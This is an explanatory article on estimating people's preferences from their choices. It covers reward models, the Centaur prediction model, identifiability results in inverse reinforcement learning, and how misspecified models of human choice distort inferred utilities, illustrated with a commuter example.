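Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, feeding its choices back into it. In one game, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swap after 50 rounds. People notice after several rounds and switch. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never did. Similarly, a rule that repeats the last choice correctly predicts almost every choice of a person who switches once, but it never switches when it plays alone.

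Binz and colleagues had run similar tests on other tasks, with better results. In one slot-machine game, Centaur earned and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but looked at how choices changed as it went on. People explore more when they have more rounds left to benefit from what they learn, and Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern.

### Is a prediction of choices an estimate of utility?

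Psychologists have also objected that Centaur doesn't explain behaviour. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it, and that Centaur lacks basic human limitations and so behaves implausibly in simple tests. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise warns against inferring from similar outputs that a model and people share a mechanism.

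A utility estimator must separate what people want from everything else that affects their choices, though it doesn't need to work like a brain. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a commuter takes the train 70% of the time after a train morning and 50% of the time after a car morning. Under the logit rule, the train's utility is 0.85 higher than the car's after a train morning, and the two are equal after a car morning. The commuter's preferences may change from day to day, or they may have a steady preference and a habit of repeating their last choice. Both explanations fit the predictions equally well, so training does not favour one over the other. Centaur has no behaviour model linking choices to utility.

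A reward model assumes that people choose between answers according to the logit rule. This lets it turn their comparisons into scores, which developers can use to rank new answers or train a chatbot. But if people favour confident answers without meaning to, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores.

Researchers can add a behaviour model to an already trained predictor. For example, they could give the predictor thousands of hypothetical choices and fit a utility function to its answers. This would save people's time, but the function would reproduce both the predictor's errors and the mistakes of the people the predictor imitates.

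Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur to improve a simple formula. In the experiment, people picked one of two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This explained the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but much less well than Centaur did. The researchers then found that in the choices Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies, counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert, fitted the data as well as Centaur, and people can read it as easily as the commuter's weights for minutes and dollars. But it describes how people use the ratings, and they might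 prefer to use them differently if they thought about it.

If a model has learned something like a person's utility function, what it learns from one kind of choice should help it predict another. Asano and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They collected about 260,000 decisions from 591 people, who each did up to six tasks, such as choosing between gambles or dividing money with others. They trained a model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

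Cross-Centaur beat both Centaur and ordinary language models in every category of task. When it predicted people's choices involving risk or delay from their choices in a different category of task, its loss was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for Centaur and 0.74 for the best ordinary model. The improvement depended on seeing the same person's earlier choices, so some individual tendencies carry over between tasks. But the gain over ordinary language models is small, and a tendency that carries over may not be a preference. For example, someone may overestimate small probabilities in every task.

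## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person wants?

It is possible to predict a person's choices perfectly without knowing what they want. The units of utility are arbitrary, though this rarely matters. Several reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour, but watching the person in more situations helps to narrow them down. Finally, nobody knows in advance how rational the person is, meaning how good they are at getting what they want, and no amount of watching can show this without further assumptions.

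### The units of utility

As we saw, doubling all the commuter's utilities and halving β has no observable effect. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. Adding the same amount to every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the person cannot affect how many steps the task takes. Amin and Singh therefore treat all such versions as one reward function, scaled from 0 to 1, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an analyst who gets everything right except β infers a rescaled reward function, which still ranks all policies correctly.

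Units matter when comparing utility between people. Suppose two commuters both want the last parking space at a station. Giving it to whoever gains more utility favours the person whose utilities are expressed in larger numbers, and neither person's choices show whether those numbers are too large.

They also matter when an analyst wants to measure disagreement. An ordinary reward model can represent a split vote between two chatbot answers only by giving them similar scores. Some newer models give each answer a mean utility and a spread, and assume that utility follows a normal distribution. Suppose a plain answer has a mean of 1 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.6, and a joke has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.8. The probability that people prefer the plain answer depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread:

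(1 − 0) ÷ √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 84%

If we double both means and both spreads, the ratio is still 1. Fang, Han and colleagues showed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026) that this holds for any set of answers. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the overall level of the means or the common scale of the means and spreads.

They solve this by adding two yes-or-no judgements about single answers, which they call anchors. Suppose people also say whether each answer is acceptable (utility above 0) and whether it is good (utility above 1). With a spread of 0.8, the joke is acceptable 50% of the time and good 11% of the time. With the doubled spread of 1.6, it would be good 27% of the time. The two percentages give two equations in two unknowns, the mean and spread of the answer's utility, so they determine both.

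The positions of the anchors are still a convention, but the judgements add information that comparisons lack, such as whether both answers are bad. However, the judgements require everyone to mean the same thing by "good". In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the method improved reward models on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge, but the anchor labels came from other reward models or language models acting as judges. The resulting scale therefore depends on those models, and the experiments don't show how consistently people would apply the thresholds.

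### Different rewards for the same behaviour

On the walk home, the commuter loses 0.1 reward for each minute and gains 1.5 for crossing the park. The table divides the routes into legs and compares these rewards with a different set.

| Leg | Commuter who likes the park | Commuter who likes the underpass |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, all the way home | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Underpass | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Park, from the underpass to home | −1.0 | −3.0 |
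| Back streets, from the underpass to home | −2.0 | −4.0 |

The two columns have the same total for each route: −2.0 for the main road, −1.5 for the park route and −2.5 for the back streets. The two commuters therefore make the same choices, even though one of them enjoys the underpass and is miserable in the park.

The second column comes from the first by potential shaping. The analyst picks any number Φ for each place, with zero for the place where the walk ends, and changes the reward for each move:

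new reward = old reward + discount factor × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

Here Φ is 2 at the far end of the underpass and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting. The commuter receives an extra 2 on reaching the far end and loses it on leaving, so it cancels out over the walk. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policy is best. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless one knows more about the environment.

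When outcomes depend on chance, people with different preferences can also make the same choice. Suppose again that the park gate is locked one evening in five. One commuter doesn't care about the gate itself, while another gains 1 unit of utility from finding it open and loses 4 from finding it locked. On average, these feelings add 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 to the second commuter's utility, so both commuters make the same choice at the station.

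Skalse and Abate proved that, if people follow the logit rule with a known β, these are the only two kinds of ambiguity left after unlimited observation in one environment. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves much more ambiguity, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result for the intended use. An assistant that plans the same walk, with the same gate, can use any of the reward functions above, but someone who reads the table to learn what the commuter enjoys may get the wrong answer.

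### Watching a person in several environments

Suppose the gate is now locked two evenings in five. For the commuter who doesn't care about the gate itself, entering the underpass is worth 0.6 × −1.5 + 0.4 × −2.5 = −1.9, which is still better than the main road's −2.0. The other commuter's feelings about the gate now lower this value by 1, to −2.9, so they should switch to the main road. We can therefore tell which commuter we are observing by the route they take after the change.

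Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a count to show why one environment isn't enough. If there are 10 places with 3 actions each, the reward function has 30 unknown numbers. The analyst observes the probabilities of the 3 actions at each place, but these sum to 1, so only 2 of them are independent. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each place. Cao and colleagues proved that observing choices made under the same rewards in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, determines the reward function up to a constant, provided the two situations differ enough and the analyst knows how noisy the choices are. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a particular set of environments suffices.

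This result covers rewards that depend only on the current place and the action. Suppose repairs block the far end of the underpass, so anyone who enters has to turn round and gets back to the station after five minutes. If the commuter gets 1.5 just for entering, they should keep going in and out all evening. If they take the main road instead, we can rule that reward out. But if the extra 2 comes from reaching the far end, the commuter no longer gets it, and both columns of the table predict the main road. No change of environment can rule out potential shaping of this kind, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

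The difference between the two columns stops being harmless if the discount factor changes. Suppose an assistant plans with the second column but gives each leg 60% of the weight of the one before. Walking back through the underpass loses 0.5 for the time and 2 for leaving the far end. A round trip is then worth 1.5 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 0, while going home through the park is worth 1.5 − 0.6 × 3.0 = −0.3, so the assistant would have the commuter walk back and forth for ever. With the first column and the same discounting, it would send them home through the park.

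Skalse and Abate proved that a reward function that fits a person's behaviour in one environment is not guaranteed to work in a different environment or with a different discount factor, even if the difference is tiny. Their result concerns the worst reward function that fits the data, and others may transfer well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem in which two experts shared a reward function but had unknown discount factors. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, they found a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour, and about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

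Behaviour reveals more when the analyst can choose the environments. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, for example, and a carmaker can ask someone to drive over different terrain. Amin and Singh proved that, if the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a few well-chosen environments are enough to determine an optimal agent's reward function, apart from its units. The exception, which they exclude, is a reward of zero for everything. It makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever an optimal agent does in any environment.

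### When nobody knows how rational the person is

Amin and Singh assume that the person behaves optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume the person's noise has a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. An observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the policy alone.

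Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions), because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. A commuter who crosses the park every evening may love the park and plan well, or hate it and plan terribly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

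An assistant can't avoid the problem by being cautious, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function. Suppose the assistant has to book the train or the car, and the commuter could value each at anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from booking an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Flipping a coin reduces the worst case to 1 on average, and no other rule does better. Every reward function fits the commuter's behaviour, so even after years of observation the assistant can't guarantee a better result than a coin flip does.

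### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Sezener's proposal applies this idea to human values by giving more weight to shorter pairs of programs. But a preference for simplicity may not favour "loves parks and plans well" over "hates parks and always does the opposite of what they want". Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be.

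| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and walks home by reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do, and always makes the worst choice |

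If a planner and a reward function fit the commuter's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the commuter's policy. Any pair that fits therefore contains a program for the policy, and can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it. Each pair in the table consists of that shortest program plus a few extra lines, so it is close to the minimum length.

A sensible account of the commuter has to be longer if it contains information that the policy does not. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does contain such information, because it has to include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they describe, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much of each price was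 bias rather than preference. Under Sezener's weighting, an absurd pair that is 50 bits shorter than the sensible one gets about a quadrillion times the weight.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. They can't prove that the sensible account is long without defining "sensible", which would come close to solving the original problem. However, another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible pair, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the new pair produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. Even if the sensible account were the shortest of all, its simplicity would therefore be little reason to choose it over one in which the commuter wants the exact opposite.

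The argument has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But designing a language to make the right answer short requires already knowing the right answer, so the loophole has little practical use.

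Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the absurd pairs either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the commuter is indifferent in some places and greedy in others.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an estimator needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and observation can't supply them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be the case.

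Most estimators in use contain a strong normative assumption. Under the logit rule, a person is more likely to choose better options, which excludes the anti-greedy and indifferent planners. The rule also treats every systematic mistake as a preference, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider the assumption too strong. They hope to find weaker assumptions that still allow an estimator to learn the rest from data.

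A single weak assumption doesn't rule out much. Assuming only that the commuter would rather walk less excludes the sign-reversed account, in which they enjoy walking. But an indifferent planner, which acts the same way whatever the reward, still fits any reward function, including one under which the commuter dislikes walking and hates the park. To exclude that planner, we also need to assume that what the commuter wants has some influence on what they do.

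People judge every day whether someone else has made a mistake. If a commuter is reading and misses their stop, nobody concludes that they wanted to go to the next town. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so when people agree about who made a mistake, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An estimator could learn these assumptions by asking people which actions were mistakes.

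This should work for slips like the missed stop, but people disagree about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard axioms. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. Estimates learned from such judgements will therefore depend on who is asked and how.

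Asking people about their mistakes doesn't avoid the need for assumptions either, because answering a question is itself behaviour. A commuter who always did the opposite of what they wanted would also give misleading answers. Taking the answers at face value is a normative assumption, though a much more plausible one than assuming that people never make systematic mistakes.

### Looking inside the decision

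Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand and must call or fold. She might want to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. Suppose Alice calls. If she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was high, she wanted the money. If she estimated it from Bob's confident manner and called because it was low, she wanted to lose.

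If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see which calculation it used. We would still have to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. With a human brain, we would first have to find the corresponding signals and work out what they represent. Brain data can therefore distinguish between explanations that behaviour can't, but only if we make assumptions about what the signals mean.

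In practice, we could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls with a losing hand, we would normally conclude that she wants Bob to win. But this conclusion again relies on a normative assumption, that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows how much we can learn from behaviour if we assume a particular kind of mistake. Its example is a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If c is 0.1, missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, and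 the doctor treats anyone whose risk is 10% or more.

If the tests always gave a definite answer, every doctor would treat the patients who were having heart attacks and send the others home. Their decisions would be the same whether c was 0.1 or 0.9, so we couldn't infer c however many cases we observed. We can infer it only from cases where the diagnosis is uncertain. For example, if a doctor treats patients with a 12% risk but not those with an 8% risk, c must be between 0.08 and 0.12.

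Laidlaw and Russell also calculated how many cases are enough:

number of cases = log(2 ÷ chance of failure) ÷ (density of cases near c × margin of error)

If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 74 cases give a 95% chance of estimating c to within 0.05. If patients with risks near the doctor's threshold are ten times rarer, it takes about 740.

The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible decisions with that information. If the analyst knows this, they can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements alone and use the same formula. If the analyst doesn't know what the doctor ignores, they can still estimate c under some further conditions, but halving the margin of error can take about four times as many cases instead of twice as many.

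By contrast, Laidlaw and Russell proved that even unlimited data may fail to determine c if the analyst assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, without specifying how they fall short. Knowing what kind of mistakes a person makes can therefore be more useful than knowing that the mistakes are small.

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because assuming that the doctor makes the best use of some of the information is a normative assumption. It excludes a doctor who wants patients to die but chooses treatments badly. The method also assumes that the analyst knows the true risks and that the doctor weighs them correctly, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people often weigh risks incorrectly. If a 10% risk feels like 20% to a doctor whose true c is 0.2, the doctor will start treating patients at 10%. The analyst will then conclude that the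 doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, rather than four times.

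## What happens when the assumed model of human choice is wrong?

Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that the car takes 30 minutes instead of 20. They think driving costs $5 more and saves no time, so they take the train on 82% of mornings instead of 62%. An analyst who assumes that the commuter knows the real travel times will misread this. The log odds of 82% are about 1.5, so the analyst's equation for the weights on minutes (a) and dollars (b) is

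−10a + 5b = 1.5

If the analyst fixes a at its true value of 0.1, b comes out as 0.5 rather than 0.3, and the estimated value of the commuter's time falls from $20 to $12 an hour. If the analyst fixes b at 0.3 instead, a comes out as zero, as if the commuter didn't care how long the journey took. An assistant using the $12 figure would refuse to pay $2.50 to save ten minutes, although those minutes are worth $3.33 to the commuter.

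Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed behaviour model and how people really choose. All estimators have some, because nobody has a complete model of human choice, and an analyst who doesn't know how rational someone is can't do without a model. Small mistakes in the model therefore need to cause only small errors in the estimate, as they do for this commuter. The estimate is $15 an hour if they think the car takes 25 minutes, and $18.75 if they think it takes 21.

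### When small mistakes stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem shows that when people choose from a continuous range, such as the settings on a thermostat, a small error in the analyst's model of choice can produce a large error in the inferred preferences. For example, someone who likes the cold might nearly always choose as the model predicts, but be strongly drawn to a band of settings at the hot end. The band is so narrow that they rarely choose a setting in it, so their overall behaviour is almost identical to the model's. But they are more likely to choose each setting inside the band than any single setting outside it. If the analyst's data happen to come from the band, the analyst will conclude that the person loves heat.

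Hong and colleagues proved that for any dataset and any assumed model, there exists a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the estimated weights is more than half the largest possible. However, this person has to depart from the model exactly where the observed choices are, and would rarely produce such data. Hong and colleagues therefore think the problem is unlikely to arise in practice.

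The encouraging theorem limits the error:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is again the Kullback–Leibler measure, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. When the logarithm of any action's probability is plotted against one of the weights, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c, so once an action starts to become less likely as the weight rises, it can't become more likely again.

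The logit rule for train and car meets the condition, since raising the weight on dollars makes the cheaper train steadily more likely. Planning problems can violate it. In Hong and colleagues' counterexample, someone stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The guarantee also weakens when people are very consistent. For the commuter's weight on dollars, the curvature is 25 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the train and 25 is the square of the $5 price difference. The curvature is 5.9 when p is 62% but only 0.25 when p is 99%, so the limit on the squared error is about 24 times as large.

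Hong and colleagues also calculated limits on how much divergence two common mistakes can cause. One is a false belief about where actions lead, like the commuter's, and the other is short-sightedness, where the person discounts later rewards more heavily than the analyst assumes. In both cases the limit shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid-world test, the limit for false beliefs is 25,000 times the largest reward times the size of the mistake. The theorem therefore guarantees that better models eventually help, but it guarantees little about any particular model.

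Their experiments are more informative about the size of the errors. In three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal and a nearer, less valuable stopping place, with a 30% chance of each step going astray. Some underestimated that chance and headed too boldly for the goal. Others were short-sighted and stopped too soon. In a simulated moon-landing game, the estimator inferred the landing pad's location by observing pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, small divergences from the assumed model caused only small errors in the estimates.

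Ten people played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten, then tried a series of behaviour models that followed this policy some of the time and near-optimal play otherwise. The more weight a model gave to the human policy, the smaller the error in the pad's estimated position. This was a fairly easy test, because only one number was unknown and the models improved by mixing in the correct model of the players' behaviour, which an analyst would not normally have.

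### When no mistake is small enough

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between weights. Doubling every reward can change the weights a lot, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. Their distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward function loses little under the other.

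They then give an exact condition for the mistakes that the logit rule and maximum-entropy IRL can tolerate. The person must behave as the model predicts for somebody with a slightly different reward function. The commuter with the mistaken belief behaves exactly like a well-informed commuter whose weight on dollars is 0.5, so the mistake is tolerable only if 0.5 is an acceptable substitute for 0.3. The condition is hard to check in practice because doing so requires knowing how the person's real rewards produce their behaviour.

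Some mistakes are easier to judge. As we saw, a wrong β is harmless. But Skalse and Abate proved that if the analyst has the discount factor even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible.

The reason is that potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to calculate it. Suppose the commuter gives each leg of the walk home 90% of the weight of the leg before, while the analyst assumes 91%. Rewards of about −0.49 for the underpass and −1.0 for the park then fit the commuter's behaviour. Subtracting 91 from the underpass and adding 100 to both the park and the back streets gives −91.49 for the underpass and 99.0 for the park. These rewards also fit, because 91% of the added 100 offsets the 91 subtracted. But at the commuter's real discount factor, they make the park route worth −91.49 + 0.9 × 99.0 = −2.39, which is worse than the main road's −2.0,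 so an assistant using them would choose the wrong route.

The same happens if the analyst is wrong about where actions lead. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the floor is slippery, so a step to the right is equally likely to end straight to the right, on the upper diagonal or on the lower diagonal. Suppose one person gains 1 wherever they land. Another loses 1 for landing straight to the right and gains 2 for landing on a diagonal. Both gain 1 on average, so they behave alike, as the two commuters did at the park gate. If the floor weren't slippery, as the analyst believes, a step to the right would be worth 1 to the first person and −1 to the second.

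Skalse and Abate also considered small changes in behaviour from any cause, including chance variation in a limited sample. The commuter takes the train 50.25% of the time if it is better than the car by 0.01 units of utility, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. A tiny error in the observed percentage can therefore reverse the estimated preference. Skalse and Abate proved that every behaviour model in which choices vary smoothly with rewards has this problem, even if the analyst rules out reward functions below a certain size.

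The commuter would lose only about 3 cents from the wrong booking, but the distance between the two preferences is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate's measure compares losses with the most that anyone could lose in the same situation, so the distance can be as large for a trivial decision as for an important one.

A nearly correct behaviour model is not enough for a guarantee in either analysis. The two analyses reach different conclusions about discount factors mainly because they consider different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, and in their experiments it had one unknown number. This rules out a reward of −91 on one leg and 99 on the next. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any move and judge the estimator by the worst reward function that fits the data. They accept that their results might not hold if some candidates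 were ruled out, as long as the true reward function remained among those considered.

Hong and colleagues' assumptions seem more accurate for a model with two weights, such as one for minutes and one for dollars. Skalse and Abate's warning matters more for a neural network that can assign almost any reward to any move, although its training may favour simpler functions. Neither paper measures how often the bad cases occur with real people.

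### A wrong list of options

An analyst can also be wrong about which options the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

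Freedman and colleagues compared different mistakes of this kind by simulating people choosing routes across four grids containing lava. The robot inferred rewards from each person's choice using either the right list of routes or a wrong one. Regret here is the value lost by using the wrong list, and "best route" means the best on either list.

| Where the best route is | The robot's mistake | Average regret |
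|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out routes the person considered | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Adds routes the person didn't consider | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds routes the person didn't consider | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical mistake was harmless. In the first two rows, if the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is then exactly zero, provided each pair of lists is equally likely to occur either way round.

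The high average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, the worst of them 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list. Suppose the trains are on strike and the car is being repaired, so a commuter takes the 50-minute bus rather than a $40 taxi. An analyst who doesn't know about the strike, the repair or the taxi thinks the commuter rejected the train and the car for the slowest option, and naturally infers that they enjoy long journeys.

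Freedman and colleagues suggest making the list too long rather than too short, which makes this reversal less likely. That advice would not have helped with the peanut shopper, where the robot's mistake was to include a bag the shopper hadn't seen. The main experiment also used random lists. When the researchers instead simulated a plausible human bias, in which people considered only routes that ended at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

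### Mistakes can be informative

If the analyst knows about the commuter's false belief, they can use it to work out b, the weight on price. A commuter who thinks both journeys take 30 minutes is choosing on price alone, so 5b = 1.5 and b = 0.3. If the commuter knew the true journey times, their choices between the same train and car couldn't separate the weights on price and time.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random error, optimism, short-sightedness and overconfidence in their control over events. In 20 randomly generated environments, seven of the eight kinds could make behaviour more informative about utility than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the degree of irrationality was right and the estimator modelled it correctly. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

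Irrational behaviour makes a person's preferences easier to estimate when it varies more with those preferences than rational behaviour does. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, except that those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. The estimator had to choose among four possible reward functions. It gave the true one a typical probability of 25% when it observed the driver who planned seven steps ahead, which is no better than guessing, and 50% when it observed the driver who planned three.

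But the analyst has to know about the irrationality. When Chan and colleagues applied the logit rule to people with other biases, the estimates could be worse than the analyst's beliefs before seeing any behaviour. Estimates were often better than the logit rule's when the analyst knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or assumed a slightly different kind of short-sightedness from the real one. All of this comes from simulations in which the researchers chose the biases, whereas an analyst studying real people would have to find out what their biases are.

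### Learning the mistakes from data

An analyst can learn the model of behaviour instead of assuming it. For example, the analyst might ask a commuter to get to a meeting as quickly as possible. If the commuter takes the train when the car would be faster, the analyst can infer that they wrongly believe the train is faster, and allow for this when interpreting their everyday travel choices. This works only if the commuter adopts the assigned goal and makes the same mistake in everyday travel.

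Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2019. Skalse and Abate describe it as learning the behaviour model and the reward function in two separate steps, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann proved it impossible to learn both at once from a single record. According to Chan and colleagues, the approach improved only slightly on the logit rule. Shah and colleagues blamed the neural network used for planning, which was less reliable than exact calculation. Hong and colleagues also report difficulty in learning biases without some prior knowledge of them.

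### A more realistic model of choice

Psychologists know a lot about some of the mistakes people make when choosing, and an analyst can build this knowledge into the behaviour model. For example, the model could include the context effect mentioned earlier, in which adding a poor third option makes an existing one more popular. Suppose 70% of a travel agency's customers prefer a trip to Paris and 30% prefer a trip to London, both with free coffee. The agency then adds the London trip without coffee as a third option, and 40% choose London with coffee.

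*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model from cognitive science that explains such effects without assuming that tastes change. In this model, people have only a rough sense of how good each option is. They also compare the options one feature at a time, with some errors, and use the comparisons to improve their estimates. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which is evidence that it is a good option. Paris doesn't clearly beat either London option, so it gets no similar boost in the person's estimates.

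Calculating the model's predictions exactly takes too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They also extended the model so that the weight on each feature can depend on the options on offer. They tested both versions on people's choices of hotels, cars and rental properties, and on their choices of which voting district was more compact. The extended version had a lower prediction loss than the ordinary logit rule, by about 6% for hotels, 5% for districts, 4% for properties and 1% for cars. For cars, an existing variant of the logit rule that also adjusts the weights to the options on offer did better than the extended version.

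These gains in prediction are modest, but the effect on the estimated utilities was much larger. In the study of voting districts, small groups of people had separately ranked six sets of districts. The utilities from the ordinary logit rule put about 58% of pairs in the same order as those rankings, compared with about 81% for the first version of the new model and 76% for the extended version. The existing variant predicted choices between districts better than the first version did, but its utilities matched the rankings on only 64% of pairs, so choosing between those two models by their predictions alone would have given worse utilities.

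This test used only six sets of rankings, and the researchers found it essential to steer their model towards plausible levels of human error. The model also needs many sets of options for training and, once trained, works only for a fixed number of options. But it can learn quickly about one person. In a test with records from 75 people, both versions predicted a person's remaining choices better than the logit models did after each of the first 25 questions.

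### Helping people to fit the model

An analyst who can talk to the commuter could tell them that the car takes 20 minutes, and the commuter's choices would then fit the analyst's assumption. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, revised in 2026, applies the same idea to people comparing clips of a delivery game. Some groups received help judging clips by their summed reward, others received help judging them by regret, and control groups received neither kind of help.

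| Kind of help | Aiming for summed reward | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score | Answers moved; estimate improved | Answers moved; estimate improved |
| Training people to work out the score | Answers moved; estimate got worse | Answers moved; estimate improved |
| Training in one game, then asking about another | Answers moved; estimate improved | No clear change in answers; estimate improved |
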